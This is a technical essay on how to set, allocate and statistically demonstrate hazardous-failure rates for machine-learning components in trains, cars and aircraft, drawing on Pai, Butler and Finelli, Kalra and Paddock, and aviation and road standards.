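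For the weather, the frequencies come from meteorological records. Some dependencies are strict: snow does not fall in warm weather, for example. Others are loose, such as the temperature tending to rise towards midday, and the engineer can adjust how closely the model follows these. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that keeps all the stated frequencies and fits the dependencies as closely as possible. Testers can draw test cases from this distribution in realistic proportions.

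The separate frequencies do not determine how often conditions occur together. Suppose heavy rain falls 5% of the time and it is dark 40% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide 2% of the time, but any figure from zero to 5% is compatible with the records. If a camera fails mainly in heavy rain at night, its calculated failure rate depends almost entirely on how often the two coincide. Wiesbrock suggests checking the modelled dependencies against real data, and it makes sense to start with the combinations in which the component performs worst.

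### Reweighting test results

A developer who already has test results does not need to discard them because the proportions are wrong. Wiesbrock's example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is

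(3/7) × 85% + (4/7) × 95% = 90.7%

Both testers would have reached this answer if they had weighted their results by the true proportions. The same calculation works for a detector tested mostly in sunshine, as long as the testers recorded the weather for each test.

Reweighting requires test results from every class that matters in use. If nobody tested the detector in snow, reweighting cannot show how it performs there. The classes must also be narrow enough that failures are about equally likely throughout each one. Wiesbrock uses this criterion to decide when to stop subdividing, but concedes that the criterion is hardly possible to apply systematically.

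Reweighting also changes the statistical uncertainty. The first tester's 100 dog images were a tenth of the sample but now carry 43% of the weight in the estimate. By the usual formula for sampling error, the 1,000 reweighted images are only about as informative as 335 drawn at random. For a failure rate, the loss of information could be much greater, because the rarely tested conditions may produce most of the failures.

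### How an average can hide a dangerous condition

Suppose that a train's obstacle detector causes hazardous failures at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour in clear weather and 10⁻⁴ per hour in heavy rain. If rain fills 1% of operating hours, the overall rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.099 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The mean time between hazardous failures is about 910,000 hours. If it rains for 5% of the operating hours, the failure rate rises to 5.095×10⁻⁶ per hour and the mean falls to about 196,000 hours. A wet year or a new route could therefore cut the published figure by more than three quarters without any change to the component.

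The calculation must average the rates, not the mean times. The means are ten million hours in clear weather and 10,000 in rain, and averaging them with the same 1% weight for rain would give 9.9 million hours, about eleven times too long.

Even the correct average doesn't match the failure rate in rain or in dry weather. It rains in 1% of hours, but about 91% of the hazardous failures happen then. The rate in rain is ten times the upper limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level in IEC 61508. The average is well below that limit, so a dispatcher who saw only the average would have no reason to slow the trains when it rained.

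In an example from Wiesbrock, the hidden condition is skin color. A detector is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most 10⁻⁸ of cases. It misses people with light skin in 10⁻¹⁰ of cases and people with dark skin in 2×10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the detector seems to meet the requirement, even though it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately.

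Developers should report separate rates when one group bears more of the risk or when the mix of conditions differs between operators. Separate rates are also useful if someone can act on them. For example, an operator could stop the trains in heavy rain, which in theory would raise the mean to ten million hours. But the rain has to be detected, and the National Academies volume points out that a detector that relies on machine learning to recognise when a system has left its permitted conditions also makes errors. If it rains heavily in 5% of hours and the detector misses one of those hours in fifty, the mean is only about five million hours.

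Averaging too early can even make the arithmetic wrong. Oboril and colleagues calculate a car's collision rate by multiplying its rate of perception errors by the probability of a traffic situation in which an error would cause a collision. They treat the two as independent. Suppose, though, that it rains 10% of the time and that rain makes both worse:

- In rain, the car makes one serious perception error every 1,000 hours, and 20% of situations are dangerous.
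- In dry weather, it makes one every 100,000 hours, and 2% of situations are dangerous.

Multiplying the overall averages gives about 4 collisions per million hours, but multiplying within each kind of weather and then adding the results gives about 20. Oboril and colleagues' full model adds up separate products for different driving conditions and speed ranges, which avoids this underestimate as long as those categories capture whatever makes both factors worse.

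If the conditions are split, each one needs enough test data to support its own rate. A fleet that meets heavy rain in 1% of its hours will collect rain data slowly. Averaging over all weather makes this shortage harder to see but does not remove it.

### Distribution shift and retraining

The National Academies volume defines distribution shift as a mismatch between the training data and the data a system encounters after deployment. For a stated failure rate, the important mismatch is between the conditions under which the rate was estimated and the conditions in service.

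The simplest change in operating conditions is a change in their proportions, such as rain rising from 1% to 5% of operating hours. If the developer knows the failure rate in each condition, they can easily recalculate the average. The danger is greatest when a rare condition becomes common, because training tends to reduce errors on common cases even when that increases errors on rare ones. The National Academies volume gives the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in one that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas.

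Other shifts change the inputs themselves. A component trained in simulation may perform worse with real cameras, and a new type of vehicle may appear on the road. Reweighting cannot help with these, because nobody has measured a failure rate for the new inputs. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile during operation and using statistical tests to detect sudden changes. These methods can show that the inputs have changed, but not how often the component will now be wrong. The National Academies volume also finds that validity depends on the training data varying in all the important ways that new inputs will, an assumption that nobody can check before deployment.

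For systems that keep encountering new things, the volume calls for a continuous loop of collecting examples and retraining. Distribution shift changes how often inputs arrive in the failure region, but retraining changes the failure region itself. Suppose retraining cuts the failure rate of the train's obstacle detector in heavy rain from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, but raises it in clear weather from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. On a route with 1% rain, the mean time between hazardous failures rises only from 910,000 to 917,000 hours. On a route with 5% rain, it rises from 196,000 to about 690,000 hours. The value of the update therefore depends on the route, and neither operator could tell from a single average that the failure rate in clear weather had risen tenfold. How much of the evidence from the old version still applies after an update is a separate problem.

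### Attacks and the absence of a natural rate

An operational profile describes inputs that arrive without regard to whether the component will fail on them, so a failure rate calculated from it doesn't account for an attacker who looks for inputs that cause failures. Suppose a certain pattern of stickers makes a car overlook a stop sign. The chance of that pattern appearing by accident might be 10⁻¹⁵ per sign, which would add almost nothing to the car's calculated failure rate, but someone who knows the pattern can put it on a sign deliberately.

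Such patterns are not hard to find. The National Academies volume reports that researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and other modifications. On RobustBench, a public benchmark for resistance to attacks, accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70% when the volume appeared in 2025.

A rate of hazardous failures from attacks therefore needs a model of the attacker. If someone attacks a fleet once every 100,000 operating hours and succeeds 30% of the time, the resulting rate is 3×10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 30 times the train detector's original rate in clear weather. But the figure of 100,000 hours depends on people's motives and opportunities, so no test of the component could supply it. If someone posted a working pattern online, attacks might become a hundred times as common overnight, and the pattern would probably work on every car with the same software.

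It is therefore sensible to leave attacks out of the main figure, as UNISIG does for European train control, and to state that they are excluded. The developer can report resistance to attack separately, as the proportion of attacks that succeed under stated assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, access and limits on what they can change. That proportion is a property of the component under a specified test, and converting it to a rate per hour requires an estimate of how often people will attack.

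### Conventional systems also depend on their environment

An engineer might reply that none of this is specific to machine learning. Relays fail more often in heat, and valves fail more often in salt air. In Butler and Finelli's account, software fails when an unpredictable environment supplies inputs that trigger faults, which applies to any program. Dong and colleagues note that testing according to an operational profile was already established practice for conventional software and was supported by industry standards. An average over hot and cold sites can mislead a relay's buyer, just as an average over rain and sunshine misleads a train operator.

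The reply is correct, so depending on its environment doesn't stop a learned component from having a failure rate. Its dependence differs from a relay's only in degree, but the difference is large. A few measurable quantities, such as temperature, humidity and vibration, account for much of the variation in a relay's failure rate, and engineers know from physics which ones to measure. A camera-based system's errors may depend on the angle of the sun, the colour of a coat, the background and thousands of combinations of these. Two scenes that look alike to a person may produce very different outputs.

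It is also harder to discover which conditions matter for a learned component. A reviewer who reads a conventional navigation program can see that it handles negative altitudes separately and ask how often the aircraft will land below sea level. Reading a trained network's parameters would not lead the reviewer to ask how often people carry umbrellas at dusk. Engineers may suspect some of these conditions in advance, but they will often learn that one belongs in the profile only after the component has failed in it.

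## Setting the target and passing it down to the learned component

A safety target is the highest acceptable rate or probability of a hazardous failure. Engineers set it for the whole system first, and then decide how much of it each part may use up. For a learned component this takes four steps:

1. Choose a tolerable rate for the hazard.
2. Draw a fault tree, which is a diagram of everything that could cause the hazard.
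3. Give the learned component a share of the tolerable rate.
4. Convert that share into a requirement that developers can test, such as the largest proportion of images in which the model may miss a pedestrian.

### Three grounds for the top figure

The quickest way to set a top-level target is to look it up on a severity scale. In civil aviation, engineers agree on the worst credible effect of a failure and read off the permitted probability. The developer then knows the target before design starts and cannot adjust it to fit the test results. But regulators wrote the scale for aircraft, and it may not suit other systems. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI systems, applies aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour to a car's emergency braking. That limit might be too strict for cars, since each carries far fewer people than an airliner,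 or too loose, since there are far more of them.

A developer can instead require the new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, as the US rail rules do for some signalling products. Dong and colleagues propose this principle, known as "globally at least equivalent", for checking the targets of systems with learned components. It avoids an argument about how much absolute risk is acceptable, because the public already lives with the old system. However, it requires a good record of the old system's hazardous failures, and it can perpetuate poor safety. An overall comparison can also hide a change in who bears the risk. For example, the rates match if the old system endangered track workers four times in ten million hours and the new one endangers people at level crossings equally often.

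Dong and colleagues also suggest human performance as a benchmark, which suits a system that takes over a person's job. The developer must then decide which people to compare it with. Suppose that drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and cause 20% of serious crashes. Sober drivers would cause about 18% fewer serious crashes per mile than drivers as a whole, so a car that only matched the overall average would be more dangerous than a sober driver. Crash statistics also omit most hazards that drivers create without hurting anyone. A developer who counts every hazardous failure of the car needs a similar count for people, which may not exist.

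These approaches can give different answers for the same system, so it makes sense to calculate more than one. Choosing between them is partly a value judgment. Levy and Perl argue that a public authority should set the target in advance, because engineering alone cannot determine how much risk people should accept. They compare the target to a speed limit, through which society implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility.

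### Dividing the target with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from the hazard and works down through its possible causes. If any one of several causes can produce the hazard alone, engineers add their rates, which is accurate as long as the rates are low. If several causes must occur together, engineers multiply their probabilities, which is valid only if the causes are independent.

Suppose a railway tolerates one failure to brake for an obstacle per million operating hours. Its engineers allow 10⁻⁷ per hour for faulty brakes, 10⁻⁷ for faulty computer hardware and the remaining 8×10⁻⁷ for missed obstacles. If a train meets an obstacle every 500 hours, the detector may miss at most one in 2,500 of them (4×10⁻⁴). If a driver is also watching and would spot half of the obstacles that the detector misses, the limit doubles to one in 1,250. The engineers have to measure the driver's success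 rate on obstacles that the detector has missed, because fog may hide the same ones from both.

The engineers choose the shares and can adjust them. In this example, adjusting them would gain little, because halving the brakes' share would raise the detector's share by only 6%.

Before building the fault tree, Dong and colleagues look for the causes with an extended form of HAZOP, a systematic method of identifying hazards. They think it is too early to expect a generic or fixed way to derive these requirements, because the technology is still changing so much.

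Fault trees in aviation normally include failure rates only for hardware. Pai also includes a rate for the neural network's wrong outputs, but not for errors in the conventional software around it.

### Pai's aircraft braking example

Pai applies all four steps to the no-entry sign detector in an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. The detector needs 6 detections in 12 images to confirm a sign.

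The number of images depends on how long the system has to detect a sign. It must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, while the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres at that speed before braking, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detecting the sign, which is enough for 12 images at ten a second.

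The top target is 10⁻³ per flight hour, the limit for a minor failure condition. Pai separates false alerts from missing ones in the fault tree. An earlier assessment of the same system treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, but Pai points out that an alert can be missing when all the equipment is working, if the learned component overlooks the sign.

The assessment allocates 4×10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, a tenth of the 4×10⁻³ that the top target allows on a four-hour flight. The aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the allocation to 2×10⁻⁴. Pai states this figure per flight or per taxi operation, but it is easier to understand as a limit per sign, since two signs at 2×10⁻⁴ each add up to 4×10⁻⁴ per flight.

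The last step is to find how often the model may miss a sign in a single image. Let p be the probability of a miss in each image. The component fails if there are at least 7 misses among the 12 images. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave some margin. The model must therefore detect the sign in at least 90% of the test images that contain one.

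Pai criticises the earlier assessment for using a less exact formula, which led it to allow a miss probability of 0.19 with a threshold of 5 detections. Pai's formula shows that this combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

Whether the detector meets the limit depends heavily on how the misses cluster. The following table is an illustration and does not come from Pai. In every row, the model misses the sign in 10% of images overall.

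| How the misses occur | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 5×10⁻⁵ | A quarter of the limit |
| Half of images missed in the 5% of approaches with sun glare, about 8% in the rest | 0.019 | 97 times the limit |
| In all 12 images of an approach or in none | 0.1 | 500 times the limit |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, because glare usually lasts longer than 1.2 seconds. A detector that missed half the images in glare and 10% in other conditions would meet the limit only if glare affected no more than about one approach in 2,600.

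Pai defends the independence assumption by saying that it only serves to define the requirements, which developers must verify with realistic, correlated images. This seems right for the requirement that the component miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, because a test on complete approaches would measure that directly. But the requirement for single images gives much less assurance, because the detector would meet it in all three rows of the table while failing the safety target in two. The figure of 0.1 is useful for choosing a model to develop, but it cannot replace a test on complete approaches.

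Pai calculates that with 26,393 independent test samples, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than 0.012 is at most 1 in 1,000. Images from the same approach are not independent, so the developer would need about 26,393 separate approaches, rather than 2,200 approaches with 12 images each. Pai also says that the requirements are too optimistic because they do not yet cover false detections in single images.

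### Why accuracy, precision and recall do not express the target

Machine learning developers usually report a model's accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the proportion of outputs that are correct. If one image in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, a detector that never reports anyone is 99.9% accurate. Precision is the proportion of reported pedestrians who are really there, so a detector that reports only the most obvious pedestrians and misses the rest could have perfect precision.

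Recall, the proportion of real pedestrians or signs that the model detects, comes closest to a safety measure. Pai's requirement is a recall of 0.9, but that number is meaningful only together with the confirmation rule and the number of signs per flight. If the component needed 10 detections out of 12 to confirm a sign, instead of 6, a model with the same recall would miss about 11% of signs, even if its misses were independent. Recall also gives a pedestrian 100 metres away the same weight as one directly in front of the car.

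None of the three measures accounts for how much harm an error does. Delseny and colleagues compare a missed pedestrian, which could be catastrophic, with a false detection, which might only cause needless braking. They discuss a proposal to assign each error a loss according to its harm and train the model to minimise the expected loss. This would be an improvement, but they note that the aviation standards define risk by severity and probability instead. Minimising an average could also allow a large reduction in needless braking to offset an extra death, whereas a severity scale limits catastrophic failures separately.

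The measures also describe a dataset rather than the system in use. Delseny and colleagues point out that even a recall of 0.999999 on a million samples supports a claim about the road only with an assumption about how close the error rate on the dataset is to the error rate on the road. The National Academies volume finds that general performance metrics are not usually enough to evaluate safety, and calls for research on metrics for specific tasks and operating scenarios.

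### What the guidance requires

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes furthest towards requiring numbers, but leaves the developer to work them out. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to data and training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer quote EASA's definition of the term in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, under which the component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance". Applicants choose suitable metrics, test the model on independent data and provide quantifiable bounds on how well it generalises.

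Such bounds can be very weak. Delseny and colleagues calculate that, for a model with a complexity measure of 100,000, a standard theoretical bound would require about 10¹⁵ training samples to guarantee that the error rate in use is within 10⁻⁵ of the rate in training. According to Pai, a more basic problem is that EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning does not make clear how to derive a model's performance requirements from the safety target.

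EASA has begun to turn this guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published a proposal covering AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply the framework to each area of aviation. In a 2026 paper, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", with a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. A number from the fault tree would be used at that link.

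The FAA has proceeded case by case. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, it agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose an advisory function at development assurance level D, the second-lowest level. The company's evidence included test results for the network's accuracy and reliability.

SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that should eventually give both regulators a common basis. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) calls it "Development and Assurance guidelines" in its title, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls it a "Process Standard". Both descriptions suggest that it will focus mainly on development rigour. The committee had aimed to publish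 it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development, and its *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. Pai's work has contributed to the committee's discussions, so the final text may include a way to derive model requirements from safety targets.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by systematic errors, random hardware failures or insufficient performance of an AI component. The developer derives the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle.

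The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Levy and Perl report that Articles 9 and 15, which set these requirements, do not specify an acceptable failure rate or what form the evidence should take, and that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk management framework doesn't either. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. EASA wrote its proposal in response to the Act's requirements for such systems, so whether aviation gets a specified acceptable failure rate is largely up to EASA.

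### Numerical targets or development rigour?

The main argument for a numerical target is that a learned component will probably make some errors even if its developers do everything right. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) make this point about software that learns from a finite set of examples in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*. They believed that the functional safety standards of the time did not allow a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. But if some errors are unavoidable, somebody has to decide how many are tolerable, and that number cannot be derived from the development process. Delseny and colleagues suggest that, if software standards recognised such errors, the specification should include a model's acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware.

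Levy and Perl add that a number makes a claim falsifiable. If a developer claims that a component fails on at most one input in 10,000, an independent tester can repeat the test and may find that the claim is wrong. A record that the developer followed every step of a process contains no such prediction.

The argument for rigour is that a number is only as good as the data behind it. A pedestrian detector could reach any required recall on a test set with no wheelchair users. A rigorous review of the data might find the gap, but repeating the test would not. Rigour also catches mistakes made outside the model's training. For example, EASA's guidance requires developers to show that moving a model from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware does not degrade its behaviour. The safety record of conventional software gives this approach some support. Levy and Perl, who want numerical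 targets for AI, say that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178.

That record comes from software that engineers wrote to explicit requirements, and some of the checks behind it do not carry over to learned components. One such check requires tests to execute every statement in the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that every input to a neural network exercises all of its neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network's errors.

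Levy and Perl's procedure shows how a numerical target can mislead. Their limit for emergency braking is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, but they compare it directly with an estimate of the probability that a random disturbance to an image, such as glare, makes the detector change its answer. At ten images a second, an error probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would produce wrong outputs at a rate of 3.6×10⁻⁵ per hour, 36,000 times the limit. The method also starts with images that the detector classified correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed in the original image.

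These mistakes in applying a number do not undermine the case for having one. Developers can test a component directly against a target as loose as Pai's 2×10⁻⁴ per sign, so relying on rigour alone would be hard to justify. The case for a number is weaker when the component's share is close to 10⁻⁹ per hour, because a fault-tree figure that nobody can test is only an assumption. EASA avoids much of this difficulty for now by not accepting learned components at development assurance levels A and B, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. At level C, which corresponds to major failures, the limit for the whole failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

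## Calculating how much testing a claimed rate requires

Supporting a claimed rate by testing alone usually requires running the system for at least three times the claimed mean time between hazardous failures without one occurring. For a target of 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten units could finish such a test in about four months. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, a thousand units would need more than three centuries.

### The failure-free test

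Under the constant-rate model, a system with failure rate λ gets through T hours without a failure with probability exp(−λT). If λ is the target, a system that exactly meets it passes a failure-free test with this probability, and a worse system is less likely to pass. The tester chooses α, the largest acceptable chance of passing a system that is no better than the target. Setting exp(−λT) equal to α and solving for T gives

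T = −ln(α)/λ

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 2.996. This is the "rule of three". For 99% confidence the multiplier is 4.6.

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The same rule applies when failures are counted per demand. If p is the highest acceptable probability of failure per demand, the test needs about −ln(α)/p demands in a row without a failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives 4,600 demands for a probability of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, and 46,000 for 10⁻⁴. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

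The 95% confidence level measures how reliably the test rejects systems that fail too often, not how likely a system that passed is to meet the target. If a company submitted only systems with twice the permitted failure rate, about 1 in 400 would pass, and all of those would still exceed the permitted rate. A failure-free record is also a weak basis for prediction. Littlewood cites a simple Bayesian argument that a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only an even chance of running for the same number again without failing.

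Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on United States roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Today's driverless fleets are much larger.

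The required distance depends heavily on which events count. Kalra and Paddock's figure falls to 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, so counting crashes instead of deaths makes the test more than a hundred times shorter.

### Tests that allow some failures

A failure-free test ends in rejection at the first failure, even if the system is good and was unlucky. The tester can plan a longer test that allows up to k failures. Let m be λT, the number of failures to expect during the test from a system that exactly meets the target. The chance that such a system passes is the sum of the Poisson probabilities of 0 to k failures:

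α = exp(−m)·(1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!)

Setting α to 0.05 and solving for m gives the length of the test as a multiple of the claimed mean.

| Failures allowed | Test length, in multiples of the claimed mean | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the target | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 39% | 97% |
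| 5 | 10.5 | 57% | 99.9% |

A system that exactly meets the target has a 5% chance of passing each of these tests.

Engineers often get the same multipliers from tables of the chi-squared distribution. For a test that stops at a fixed time with n failures, Quanterion's *Confidence Bounds on the Mean Time Between Failure for a Time-Truncated Test* recommends 2n + 2 degrees of freedom. This amounts to assuming that the next failure was about to happen when the test ended, and it gives a bound even with no failures.

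The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before the test starts. If the tester plans a failure-free test and, after one failure, extends it from 3.0 to 4.7 times the claimed mean, a system that exactly meets the target gets two opportunities to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

The rule of three is easy to confuse with the "three times rule" in US defence testing. Under the three times rule, testers run the system for three times the required mean time between failures and accept it if it fails at most once (STAT T&E COE, 2013). The test is as long as a failure-free test at 95% confidence, but allowing one failure reduces the confidence to 80%.

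### Planning for both kinds of error

A test can pass a bad system or reject a good one. Statisticians call the first the consumer's risk and the second the producer's risk, and in the standard method that the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes, the tester fixes both in advance. This requires two failure rates: the limit, and the better rate that the developer expects the system to achieve. (Butler and Finelli use α for the risk of rejecting a good system, the reverse of its meaning in the formulas above.)

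Suppose a test must give a system whose mean time between hazardous failures just equals the claimed mean a 5% chance of passing, and a good system at least an 80% chance. If the good system's mean is ten times the claimed mean, the test can allow one failure and run for 4.7 times the claimed mean. If it is five times the claimed mean, the test must allow two failures and run for 6.3 times the claimed mean. If it is only twice the claimed mean, the test must allow twelve failures and run for 19.4 times the claimed mean, because the two systems produce such similar results.

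Wiesbrock gives an approximate formula for planning a test of a learned component. If p₀ is the limit on its failure probability and p₁ the probability that the developer expects, both small, the number of test cases is about

n = (z₁√p₁ + z₀√p₀)²/(p₀ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 0.84 for a 20% risk of rejecting the good system, and z₀ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of passing one at the limit. When p₁ is half of p₀, n is about 20/p₀, close to the exact answer. Small improvements take a very large amount of testing to demonstrate because the denominator contains the squared difference between p₀ and p₁.

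Kalra and Paddock calculate how far a car with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive to pass a test showing that it is safer. Their first result is 5 billion miles, but at that distance the car would have only a 50% chance of passing. An 80% chance would require more than 11 billion miles, which is about 124 times the average distance between deaths and would take their 100 cars 518 years. If the car were only 5% safer, the distance would be 215 billion miles. These figures treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

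*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This does not affect the 275 million mile figure, which comes from the exact formula. It matters little for the 11 billion mile figure, because the safer cars would be involved in about 100 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to be fairly accurate.

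In practice, a developer who wants a test of reasonable length needs a system several times better than the target. That margin has to come from the design, because testing for longer does not improve the system.

### Butler and Finelli on very low rates

Butler and Finelli's argument against testing for very low rates uses a stricter target than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Their example allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which is a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. At ten inputs a second, this is the limit of 2.78×10⁻¹⁵ per input.

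Butler and Finelli first calculate how long a test would have to run before one failure could be expected. Testing one unit would take 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 units at once would take 114 years. They say fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten units.

Even one failure would provide little evidence about the failure rate. In an appendix, Butler and Finelli compare a good system, with a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, with a bad one that fails ten times as often. If the test stops at the first failure and has a 5% chance of rejecting the good system, it will accept the bad one more than half the time. To reduce the chance of accepting the bad system to about 1%, testers must wait for three failures, which would take 342 years on average with 10,000 units.

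### Why fixing faults does not shorten the test

Developers normally fix a fault when a test reveals it, so the time between failures tends to lengthen. A reliability-growth model uses this trend to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. If these predictions were accurate at very low failure rates, developers could use the whole debugging history as evidence instead of starting a new test of the final version.

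Butler and Finelli try this on data from an earlier experiment in which testers removed bugs from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after testers removed the first bug and 0.0008 after they removed the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of these probabilities implies that each fix makes failures about four times rarer. If the trend continued, the program's failure probability per input would fall to 2.78×10⁻¹⁵ after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

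Littlewood explains that debugging has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, increasing the mean time to failure from 289 to 1,054 seconds took nearly twelve times as much total testing. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years.

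Littlewood considers the possibility that the last fix introduced a new fault an even more serious problem for safety-critical software. The earlier failure data doesn't limit how bad that fault could be. The conservative solution is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free operation since the fix. This seems even more appropriate for a learned component, because retraining can change its output for any input, whereas a programmer who corrects one line can at least examine what else depends on it.

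In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of data from Waymo's self-driving cars, including 528 disengagements, in which control switched to the human driver. After the models were corrected for their past errors, the better ones predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They recommend such models for planning tests but not for deciding whether serious failures are rare enough. If the latest update had made the cars much more dangerous, the models' predictions would not change until the next failure.

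### Can faster execution make the test feasible?

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that seldom receive an input in use but run quickly in tests. If each test takes R seconds and each input has a probability p of causing a failure, the expected time to the first failure is R/p. For a fixed hourly target, a system that receives fewer inputs per hour can have a higher p, which shortens this expected time. They calculate the following times for the same ten-hour mission, with R fixed at 0.1 seconds.

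| Inputs received in use | Expected test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They doubt that the exception helps much, because slower systems usually do more work on each input, which increases R. Testers must also decide whether every answer is correct, which is why *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), an earlier version of the paper, calls it "very optimistic" to assume tests 1,000 times faster than real use.

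Parallel computing has widened the exception since the 1990s. With a thousand computers, 31.7 years of testing would take 12 days. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports tests of a control algorithm already in service that ran at 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could run the 4.61 million tests needed to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence in under eight minutes. Within a day, it could test every possible input to a program that reads three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags.

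Most of the computing time in Ashmore's tests went into checking the answers. Without the checks, each core could run about a million cases a second, some 3,000 times as many as with them. His checker was an executable version of the formal specification, and no such specification exists for recognising a pedestrian.

For example, a learned component that inspects one image of a railway bridge every hour, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, would need a failure-free test of 30 million images at 95% confidence. A computer that handles 1,000 images a second could process them in about eight hours. If a person needs ten seconds to label each image, labelling them all would take 83,000 hours, or about 46 years of full-time work. If the labels were wrong for 1 image in 200, someone would also have to re-examine about 150,000 apparent failures. A large company could afford all this,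 so the component may fall within Butler and Finelli's exception, but the images would have to come from many bridges in many conditions. A thousand pictures of the same bridge on the same afternoon provide little more evidence than one.

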